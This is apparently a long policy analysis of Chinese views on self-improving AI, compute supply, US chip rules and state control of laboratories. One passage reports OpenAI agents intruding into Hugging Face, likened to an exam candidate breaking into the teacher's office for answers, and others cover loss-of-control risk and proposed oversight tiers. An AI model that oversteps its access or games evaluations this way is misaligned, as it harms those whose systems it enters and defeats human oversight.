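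It may not give them much power over automated research. Suppose ByteDance had agents that designed, trained and tested its next model. ByteDance would be both developer and user, so it could satisfy the rule about the final say by having a manager approve the result, even if nobody at the company understood how the agents had reached it. A standard for products on sale might not apply to those agents.

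The *Economic Observer* commentary gives an idea of what rules for the research itself might look like. It proposes five tiers:

| What AI does in the laboratory | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Gives ordinary help to researchers | No extra limits |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limit its access to resources and require outside tests |
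| Does most of the research and development | Require a special permit and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | Ban unsupervised development; allow experiments only with the tightest security and joint international evaluation |

The commentator also suggests splitting up the loop, so that no single AI system proposes a change, makes it and judges whether it worked. People would have to approve every major change before it took effect. These ideas come from a newspaper commentator, and neither the May policy nor the public description of the draft standard includes anything like the special permit. A government that expected its laboratories to automate most of their research within two or three years would probably want such a permit, at least to know which laboratories were close to doing so.

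### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by jacquesthibs (2026).

*Qiushi* is the theoretical journal of the Central Committee, and officials read it to learn how the leadership wants them to think about a subject. Matt Sheehan considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Cyberspace Administration's website had already linked loss of control to human survival, but mostly for an audience of specialists and companies. *Qiushi* reaches provincial governors and county Party secretaries who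 have never read a safety framework.

How much the article matters depends on whose view it represents. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, but it also prints much less authoritative articles by ministers, heads of institutes such as Yu, and its own staff. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the November warning as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. They are probably right, because the article doesn't call for slower development, and a change of policy would normally give officials something new to do.

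The warning appeared in *Qiushi* just before the summit, so it could have been meant for Washington. The timing may also be a coincidence, because *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month.

There is also a dispute about the translation. The Chinese phrase is *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is the usual word for a volcanic eruption or an outbreak of disease, and people also use it for a surge of almost any kind. The term "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described what is now called recursive self-improvement. Chinese writers discussing Good's idea can use a different word, *baozha*, which means an explosion like that of a bomb. The *Economic Observer* uses *baozha*, and so does *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an article on recursive self-improvement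 from the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

Both translations describe a threat to human survival, but an explosion in Good's sense requires AI to do AI research, while a burst could come from bigger data centres or a human discovery. If the looser translation is right, the article is much like the 2025 framework, since both describe a sudden jump in ability without a clear cause. The article would then be good evidence that a senior Party journal takes the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that its editors expect AI to automate AI research.

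### Disagreement among Party writers

Other Party publications describe AI very differently. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, ran an essay in which Yang Jianlei called AI a new kind of "production tool" that has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility. He warned that mistaken ideas, including panic about machines replacing humans, could lead to strategic misjudgement. He expects AI to move into robots, larger computing systems and scientific research. He does not list AI that improves AI among these trends, though it could count as scientific research.

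Yang writes in the Marxist tradition, in which tools raise productivity and people decide what to produce. Tools can break or be misused, but they have no goals of their own. The November article imagines AI that does have its own goals. The Party's journals would probably not print both views if the leadership had settled whether AI could have such goals.

The July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, signed Zhong Yan, tried to combine the two positions. Zhong was responding to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard loss of control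 as a real risk, but he insisted that refusing AI was never the answer and blamed the incident on lax American regulation.

The subject had been respectable for some time by then. In January the *People's Daily* published a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. During 2026, officials who wanted to raise the danger at work could therefore cite a Party newspaper that had already done so.

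### What the laboratories say they want

Chinese laboratories talk about self-improving AI much more openly than officials do, and with less alarm. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, while Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That would explain why they are less alarmed, since people who expect AI to level off at about the ability of a good engineer would see automated research as a way to add more engineers.

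"Fully self-training" could describe several quite different things:

- The model writes practice problems for itself and learns from checking its answers.
- The model also writes the training code and runs the experiments.
- The model decides what to try next and builds its successor, with people only approving the result.

Laboratories in both countries already do the first of these to some extent. Only the last would be the kind of automated AI research that could produce an intelligence explosion. Zhipu is also publicly listed, so it has reason to choose an impressive phrase.

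Song-Chun Zhu, who heads one of the state's AGI institutes, is very sceptical of such talk. He told the state broadcaster CGTN that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Zhu isn't a neutral judge, because he is promoting a rival approach through his own project, a simulated child called Tong Tong. But Geopolitechs also observes that many companies have no agreed definition of AGI, and that their public statements about it often reflect one person's opinion. Statements about self-improvement should be treated with the same caution.

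### A roadmap by 35 researchers

The most detailed Chinese work on the subject is *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that 35 researchers published in September 2026. Some of them work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the paper sets out five levels of recursive self-improvement:

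1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what it will learn next.
4. AI decides how to adapt after people have started using it.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 earlier papers into these levels. They put 75.4% in the lowest two and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, in the highest. A paper can demonstrate one small example of AI changing how it improves while the laboratory that published it still builds its models in the ordinary way, so these papers do not show that any laboratory has reached level 5. The roadmap treats lasting gains over several generations of models as an unsolved problem. Huxiu puts most current systems at levels 2 and 3 and names two obstacles to further progress. Models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and judgement about which research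 is worth doing is hard to automate.

The researchers expect programming to be the easiest route, because software tests show immediately whether a change works. Robotics and medicine give slower and more expensive feedback. AI research falls in between, since code takes seconds to test but training a large model can take months.

The levels measure which decisions AI makes, not how fast it makes them. A level 1 system that carried out human designs very quickly could speed up a laboratory a great deal, and a level 5 system might be slow and fairly harmless. Even at level 5, people could set the goals, protect the tests, control access to computing power and veto a release.

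American companies use speed or cost to test whether AI research has been automated. OpenAI's safety framework treats fully automated AI research as a "Critical" capability. One sign of it would be developing each generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's policy at that point is to halt further development until it has defined suitable safeguards.

The Rundown AI points out that American companies list automated research as a danger, while the roadmap presents it as a milestone. This is partly because the companies' lists are in safety policies, while the roadmap is a research paper. Shanghai AI Lab, one of the institutions behind the roadmap, had considered the danger a year earlier. Its 2025 paper *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested models for "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" and found that none had reached the lab's early-warning level.

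Interest in the subject is growing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites at least four other papers on self-improving AI from August to October 2026. But papers are easy to produce, and they provide little evidence of how a company trains its main model.

### What anyone has measured

METR has estimated that AI helped to double Anthropic's rate of progress, but nobody has published a similar estimate for a Chinese company. To make one possible, a company would have to disclose how much of its research AI completes, how long the work takes, what it costs and how often people have to step in, and Zhipu's slogan includes none of this information.

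Chinese writers take most of their examples from the United States. The *Economic Observer* names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as companies whose models have some features of self-improvement. It counts the self-improvement loop as complete only if AI identifies a weakness, proposes an improvement and carries it out, the result passes an independent evaluation, and each round needs less human help than the last. In July, even the American cases met only part of this test.

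Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, gives another reason to discount the announcements. She argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and assume a few examples are representative.

Chinese laboratories may also gain less from automating the same tasks. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that limited computing power forces Chinese developers to make trade-offs, and experiments need computing power however clever the researcher is. Suppose an American laboratory spends 30% of its research time waiting for experiments to run, and a Chinese one spends 60%. These figures are invented. If AI makes all the other work ten times faster, the time needed falls as follows:

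- In the American laboratory, 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 10 = 0.37 of the old time, which is a speed-up of 2.7 times.
- In the Chinese laboratory, 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.64 of the old time, which is a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

AI could raise both figures by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power they need, and laboratories with few chips would benefit most. Still, a Chinese lab director who expects a modest speed-up may be right about what automation would do for a company short of chips. The danger for Beijing is that officials will hear this forecast from Chinese companies and assume it also applies to American ones.

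### Whether those who fear it expect it soon

The official texts give little sign that Chinese leaders expect AI to automate AI research soon. The 2024 framework says only that loss of control can't be ruled out in the future, and the May policy covers agents that companies sell today. The five-year plan runs to 2030 but gives AGI one clause, with no target or budget. If its drafters had expected AI to take over AI research by then, they would probably have planned for it.

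This evidence has gaps. The drafters finished the plan in early 2026, before METR's assessment and most of the summer's incidents. Officials who expect an early breakthrough might also keep quiet to avoid alarming the public or showing Washington how worried they are. They can't be unaware of the forecasts, because the Chinese technology press reports them. Huxiu, for example, gives a range of three to ten years for superintelligence. But if many officials expected an early breakthrough, it would be hard to keep that belief out of every budget and rule, and so far there are few signs of it in either.

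The regulators and Party writers who describe the danger therefore seem to regard it as a problem for later. The laboratories are working on self-improvement now but seem less afraid of it. The effect on policy depends on which beliefs the top leadership adopts:

| Is self-improving AI dangerous? | Is it coming soon? | Who seems closest to this belief | Likely policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Some Chinese safety researchers | Urgent limits, a crash programme, or both |
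| Yes | No | Regulators; the November *Qiushi* article | Frameworks, standards and talks, with laboratories free to continue |
| No, or easily managed | Yes | Zhipu and Tencent, judging by their remarks | Chips and money for the laboratories, with few new rules |
| No, or easily managed | No | Yang's essay in *Hongqi Wengao* | Wide use of AI in the economy |

Beijing's actions so far best fit the second and fourth rows. The government is spreading AI through the economy while writing safety standards, and it has not restrained the laboratories or taken them over.

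If Chinese leaders thought self-improving AI was both dangerous and close, they would still have to choose between racing and seeking limits, and their choice would depend partly on what they feared. They would want limits that also bound the United States if they feared that nobody could control such a system, but would want a system of their own if they mainly feared one under American control. Zhong's commentary and the spy chief's article in September both present the danger largely as an American one, which makes a race easier to justify than a joint limit.

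Beliefs about timing could also change faster than beliefs about danger. A demonstration in a Chinese laboratory, or a convincing intelligence report about an American one, could persuade the leadership within weeks that automated research was close. The *Qiushi* article would matter most then, because officials who wanted an urgent response would not first have to persuade the Party to take the subject seriously.

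## Whether the state could concentrate chips, firms and researchers

If China's leaders concluded that automated AI research was close and decided to race, they could order the leading laboratories to work together, and the laboratories would probably obey. But the order would not produce more chips, which are what China lacks most.

### How much computing power China has

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China's total computing power in 2026 is equivalent to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Chinese companies rent about a million of those H100 equivalents in foreign data centres. Smuggled chips make up another fifth of the total, according to the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

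Without the rented and smuggled chips, about 2.7 million remain. China's official figure is similar. A senior official at a government research centre said that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). At one petaflop per H100, that equals about 2.6 million H100s. The two figures may match partly by luck, since the official one may include some smuggled chips.

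These totals are rough. An earlier chip count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached only 2.7 million, even with rented and smuggled chips included. A colleague who worked backwards from Chinese users' needs got 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk warned that both estimates could contain errors that happened to cancel out.

China probably has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million H100s, growing 3.3-fold a year. If that total is for the end of 2025 and growth has continued at that rate, the total is now about 50 million. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Chinese officials and academics sometimes give a higher share for China, such as the 21% in Li's *China's share of global computing capacity likely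 to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), but that figure covers computing of every kind.

Chinese chipmakers are selling much more than they used to. About 2 million AI chips were delivered in China in the first half of 2026, of which Nvidia supplied 34% and Huawei 28%, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the research firm IDC. Nvidia's deliveries had fallen by 44% in a year. But IDC's figures count weak and strong chips equally. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide, ServerNews reports. Nvidia also still dominates the training of the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

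The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of that output is usable. More money would help only slowly, because CXMT first has to learn how to make the memory reliably.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

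China took fewer American chips than it could have. Washington agreed in late 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). Beijing held up the imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and case by case, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped all shipments, according to *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (Business Today).

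Chan's first sign of a race was that Beijing would import as many advanced American chips as it could get. For most of 2026, Beijing instead turned chips away to help Huawei in the long run. It would hardly have done so if it expected the next two years to decide the race.

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its share of chips suggests. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. It attributes much of this to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may now grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

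### The American rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The US Commerce Department closed most of that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its main provisions, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, are:

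- Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Linked data centres count as one.
- Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, except for companies with American headquarters.
- Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions.

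The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company needs permission for the new use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because they are in bigger clusters. It also estimates that the rule would add about six months to the United States' lead. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to have computing power equal to 8.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Strict enforcement could therefore remove nearly a third of that computing power.

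Tencent has already warned that its models will be delayed. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are in a worse position. They make no profit and need to keep releasing new models to raise money, Hindustan Times reports.

Enforcement is uncertain. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it, and critics accuse the department of having stalled action against smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington will probably end up somewhere between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in negotiations. Chinese companies may also rent chips through middlemen in places such as Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, but it can't be enforced on rentals that nobody detects.

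Beijing objected the day after the announcement. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry gave a specific measure or a date. Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and China's account of their meeting did not mention chips.

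The threat is still credible. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China replied the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved their measures. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, is more likely to be the red line. That makes sense, because losing the equipment would hurt China's effort to replace American chips altogether, while the immediate harm from losing rented chips falls on its laboratories. Beijing can also wait until February to see whether Washington enforces the new rule.

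### What pooling would add

The most obvious emergency measure would be to pool the leading laboratories' chips. If five laboratories could each devote the same amount of computing power to their largest training run, combining it all would allow a run at most five times as large. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the computing power used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, so perfect pooling would provide a one-time gain equal to about one year's growth, without adding to China's total supply of chips.

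Real laboratories would gain less. The assumptions in this table are invented, except that the second row uses ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips:

| Situation | Largest possible run, compared with the biggest laboratory's run before pooling | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal laboratories, nothing lost | 5 times | 12 months |
| A third of the chips are rented abroad and can't be pooled | 3.3 times | 9 months |
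| One laboratory already had 40% of the chips | 2.5 times | 7 months |

Chips in different cities, or from different makers, also work together poorly. Chinese laboratories use both Nvidia and domestic chips, and the domestic makers' software is often incompatible.

Pooling might still let China match an American model for a while, since a gap of six or seven months is smaller than the gain from pooling in the best case. But if the United States had 16 times China's training capacity and each country divided its capacity equally among five laboratories, all five Chinese laboratories together would have less than a third of the capacity of one American laboratory. Washington could also respond by pooling American capacity.

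The state could concentrate more computing power by using chips outside the leading laboratories. Most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't at those laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of China's is in company clouds and public computing centres, 52 of which have more than 10,000 chips each, 24 часа reports. But those chips run the office assistants, factory systems and government services that the AI+ initiative is supposed to spread.

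Automated research would make this competition worse because a laboratory needs chips to train the final model, to run the many smaller experiments that show which ideas work, and to run the AI workers that write the code and read the results. If a laboratory has 50,000 chips for research and each AI worker occupies one, 10,000 workers leave 40,000 chips for experiments, or four for each worker. With 25,000 workers, the laboratory has many more ideas but can test fewer of them, because only one chip is left for each worker.

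A larger programme would do more harm to the wider economy. The same Chinese official expects that running models for users will take 85% of AI computing power, which would leave 15% for training and research. Doubling that 15% would cut the computing power available to users by about 18%, which businesses would notice but could probably cope with. Quadrupling it would cut users' share by more than half, and Beijing could then hardly meet its AI+ targets.

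Chinese chips would be more useful in this effort than their record in training suggests. An AI worker writing code puts much the same load on a chip as a chatbot answering a customer, and Huawei's chips handle that kind of work better than they handle large training runs. A planner could therefore keep Nvidia chips for training and run AI workers on domestic ones.

### How the state can direct a private laboratory

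Beijing has several ways to influence private companies without taking them over. Party rules require a branch wherever three or more Party members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A branch in a private laboratory has no formal right to do this, but it gives officials information and a contact inside the laboratory.

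Small shareholdings can give the state more direct influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. Zhipu has taken much larger sums from city investment funds, including those of Hangzhou and Chengdu. But a city that invests in a laboratory usually wants offices and tax revenue in return, so it might resist a plan to move the researchers to Beijing.

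The government can also steer laboratories through what they buy and sell. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep such mandates regardless of which chips the US government allows Nvidia to sell. Some local governments offer cheaper electricity to data centres that use domestic chips, and vouchers that help small companies rent computing power. A laboratory that can no longer rent computing power in Malaysia may find it hard to refuse access to a state computing centre. Beijing might therefore gain control of the smaller laboratories by providing the computing power they need to survive.

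Controls on researchers are cruder. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained. Some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, according to The Information. Such limits keep knowledge in the country, but they also stop researchers from learning abroad and give Chinese scientists in the United States a good reason not to return.

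The Manus case shows that Chinese officials will try to keep an AI company even after it has moved abroad. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research. Its founders started it in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and closed most of the Chinese operation. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

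Moving to Singapore therefore did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, mainly because its founders could still be held in China. The order did less to protect the technology, since Meta had already had months to learn how the product worked. The order may also lead future founders to leave China earlier, before they have anything Beijing wants to keep. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so Beijing would presumably act faster if a foreign company tried to buy DeepSeek, which develops its own.

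### Whether central direction would help

One argument for central direction is that Chinese laboratories duplicate much of each other's work. Several use scarce chips to train broadly similar models, and each has to adapt its software to domestic chips. A single programme could do that work once, share the results of failed experiments and protect one site from spies instead of a dozen. It could also keep good researchers employed if their companies ran out of money. Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips, and the state can provide capital quickly.

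Central direction works best when it is already clear what to build. The engineers behind China's first atomic bomb knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how one worked. If an American laboratory proved that AI could automate research but kept its method secret, Chinese researchers would know that it was possible but not how to do it. Five laboratories trying different methods would then be more likely to succeed than one laboratory trying the method a committee preferred.

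The state's record of choosing winners is mixed. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as leaders of national AI projects. Alibaba is still among the best. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own Nvidia chips, and Moonshot was founded only in 2023, so a planner allocating chips in 2022 could not have chosen it. Zhipu is a partial exception because it came out of Tsinghua, a state university, and has had plenty of public money, but it still had to compete with the others for users.

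Official pressure may also have delayed DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips. Under a central programme, it might not have been free to switch back.

The drawbacks of a full merger of the laboratories seem to outweigh the benefits while China is trying to catch up with several different American methods. A merger would make more sense if one method had clearly won and the remaining problem was scaling it up. Until then, Beijing could get much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by sharing software and giving the best laboratories priority for chips. Even setting priorities for chips would be hard for officials, because someone would have to tell the other laboratories,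 and the cities that invested in them, that they had not been chosen.

### Why companies give their models away, and when Beijing would stop them

Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. They do so largely because chips are scarce, and people who run a model on their own machines don't use the company's chips. Publishing also helps a company attract investors, engineers and some paying customers.

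The company also gets free improvements. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the best versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The advantage was largest for small models. They also found that Chinese developers copied open AI projects to work on them more often around the time of major American restrictions. The increase was 0.143 copies per project a week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, against almost none for American projects. The effect is small, and the timing doesn't prove that the restrictions caused it.

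Open models help the state spread AI quickly through an economy in which many companies would not pay much for it. They also reduce the risk that a foreign supplier could cut Chinese users off. Jin and colleagues trace both aims through official plans going back to 2015. As long as the best American models are better, Beijing loses little from the release of open models, because American laboratories have little need for Chinese models.

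Chinese companies would have less reason to publish their models if one took the lead, because competitors could then use it too. They would also have less reason if they had enough chips to serve their own customers, since giving models away would then lose them more money. The risk that published models will be used for hacking is another reason to stop, and the export rules proposed in October would give officials a legal basis to block publication.

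Automated research would probably be Beijing's strongest reason to forbid Chinese laboratories from releasing their models. A laboratory that published a model able to do a researcher's job would speed up its American rivals more than itself, because with 16 times as much computing power for training, they could run more copies and test more ideas. This would be true even if the model was no better than the American ones.

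## How the party-state has changed course before

Beijing has ways to direct AI laboratories and discourage layoffs. Six earlier changes of course give some idea of how soon it would use them and what it would give up to do so. The largest, the state-enterprise layoffs of the late 1990s, is also the hardest to reconcile with the view that Beijing puts jobs first.

### The state-enterprise layoffs

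A job in a state factory used to bring housing, health care and a pension, and workers expected to keep it for life. By the 1990s many of these factories were losing money. At the Party congress of September 1997, Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, called for "cutting workers to increase efficiency". Hurst's essay *Xiagang*, named after the Chinese word for these layoffs, reports that firms then received quotas for the share of staff to lay off. Some had to lay off workers they needed.

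The government counted 28.18 million people laid off from state enterprises between 1998 and 2003, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (2004). That was equal to about 11% of urban employment in 2003. The same share today would be about 52 million people. Hurst cautions that many of those laid off were not newly jobless. Factories in the north-east had been shedding workers since the 1980s and hiding it because a socialist state was not supposed to have unemployment.

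National help came only about a decade after mass layoffs began in the north-east. In May 1998, the Party and the State Council held a conference on supporting laid-off workers. State enterprises set up re-employment centres, which paid a basic allowance for up to three years, covered insurance premiums and offered training. Anyone still out of work could then draw unemployment insurance, and after that a minimum allowance for poor households. About 24 million people had registered at the centres by 2003, and nearly 19 million of them had found new jobs, according to China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004). These official figures don't measure the quality of the jobs. Human Rights Watch found that employment agencies were telling skilled, middle-aged workers to expect only unskilled work.

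In spring 2002 about 50,000 oil workers in Daqing and 30,000 industrial workers in Liaoyang protested, according to the Chinese labour movement researcher Leung (2002). They were angry about severance terms, unpaid wages and lost benefits. Human Rights Watch reports that prosecutors indicted four organisers in Liaoyang and that the national media ignored the protests. In Fushun, where miners had blocked roads and railways, officials used little force and made a single payment of 75 yuan, or about $9. The authorities were gentler with these workers than with people who tried to found political parties, perhaps because the constitution says that the working class leads the country.

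But the layoffs continued. According to Hurst, they slowed from about 2005 and almost stopped after the 2008 financial crisis, by which time more than 60% of state-sector jobs had gone. The Party had largely finished what it set out to do. This is strong evidence against the claim that China's leaders always choose stability over productivity.

It is weaker evidence that they would do the same again. Private firms and self-employment added about 36 million urban jobs between 1990 and 2003, so many laid-off workers had somewhere to go. Office workers displaced by AI may not have a growing sector to move into.

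The Party has also become more generous to people it puts out of work. Between 1998 and 2003 the central government set aside 73.1 billion yuan for laid-off state workers, or about 2,600 yuan each. That was less than four months of the average urban income per head in 2003. When Beijing began closing coal mines and steel mills in 2016, it promised 100 billion yuan for 1.3 million coal workers and about 500,000 steelworkers. That was roughly 55,000 yuan each, or about 20 months of average urban income at the time. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* mentions only the coal workers. In the coal city of Wuhai, the money helped pay for early retirement and severance, and the paper reports no petitions there.

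Paying 55,000 yuan each to ten million people displaced by AI would cost 550 billion yuan. In 2016 Beijing also expected local governments to contribute about as much as it did, and most local governments could not afford that now.

### Delivery riders and their algorithms

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how the food delivery apps Meituan and Ele.me treated their riders. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018, according to a translated extract in Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*. Riders ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and some died. State media joined the criticism, and both companies offered small changes the next day.

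Ten and a half months later, on 26 July 2021, seven national bodies led by the market regulator issued guidelines for the delivery apps. The apps were to relax their time limits and stop judging riders by the "strictest algorithm". They were also to ensure that riders working normally earned at least the local minimum wage, and to send riders no orders for 20 minutes after four hours of continuous deliveries. In August the Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation on algorithms, including those the apps used to assign orders.

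Police also detained riders who tried to organise strikes. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes this mix of arrests and concessions as long-standing practice. Small strikes over pay continued in several cities after police arrested one organiser, according to Global Voices (2021).

The companies bore most of the cost. Meituan lost $60 billion of its market value in the two days after the guidelines came out. Not all of the loss was due to the guidelines, because Beijing had published its ban on for-profit tutoring that same weekend and investors were selling Chinese technology shares generally.

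Sheehan and Du also think *Renwu* was lucky with its timing. A few years earlier, when the government was championing these companies, officials might have considered the article too inflammatory. By late 2020 the leadership wanted to rein the companies in. The government supports AI companies today, so an exposé of office automation might achieve less.

Platforms and regulators are still making corrections six years later. According to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), the apps have only recently begun trying to stop the delivery clock while a rider waits at a red light. In April 2026 the Party and State Council offices ordered platforms to file their algorithms with regulators. People's Daily's *New policy to strengthen rights for new occupations* calls this mandatory filing system the first of its kind, but Meituan and Ele.me had already filed algorithms under the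 earlier regulation. The new requirements seem to be that platforms must file before they use an algorithm and review it regularly afterwards.

In October the labour ministry went further and proposed national rules on minimum pay, rest and fines, according to *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026). Unlike the 2021 guidelines, the draft would make platforms legally liable for breaking the rules.

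Stephen G. uses the delivery riders as a precedent for how Beijing might respond to job losses from AI. But the riders were protesting how an algorithm managed them, and the number of riders has since grown from about 6 million to more than 10 million. Giving workers more time per delivery is much easier than keeping people in jobs that a company no longer needs.

### Robotaxis in Wuhan

Apollo Go had more than 500 driverless cars in Wuhan when the city's taxi drivers petitioned against it in July 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers as service gains popularity*. The city had 18,000 licensed taxis, so the robotaxi fleet was less than 3% as large, even before counting ride-hailing cars. Competition from other human drivers was probably a bigger threat to taxi drivers' incomes, though driverless cars were easier to blame. China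 had more than 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in May 2024, about twice as many as in July 2021, NBC New York reports.

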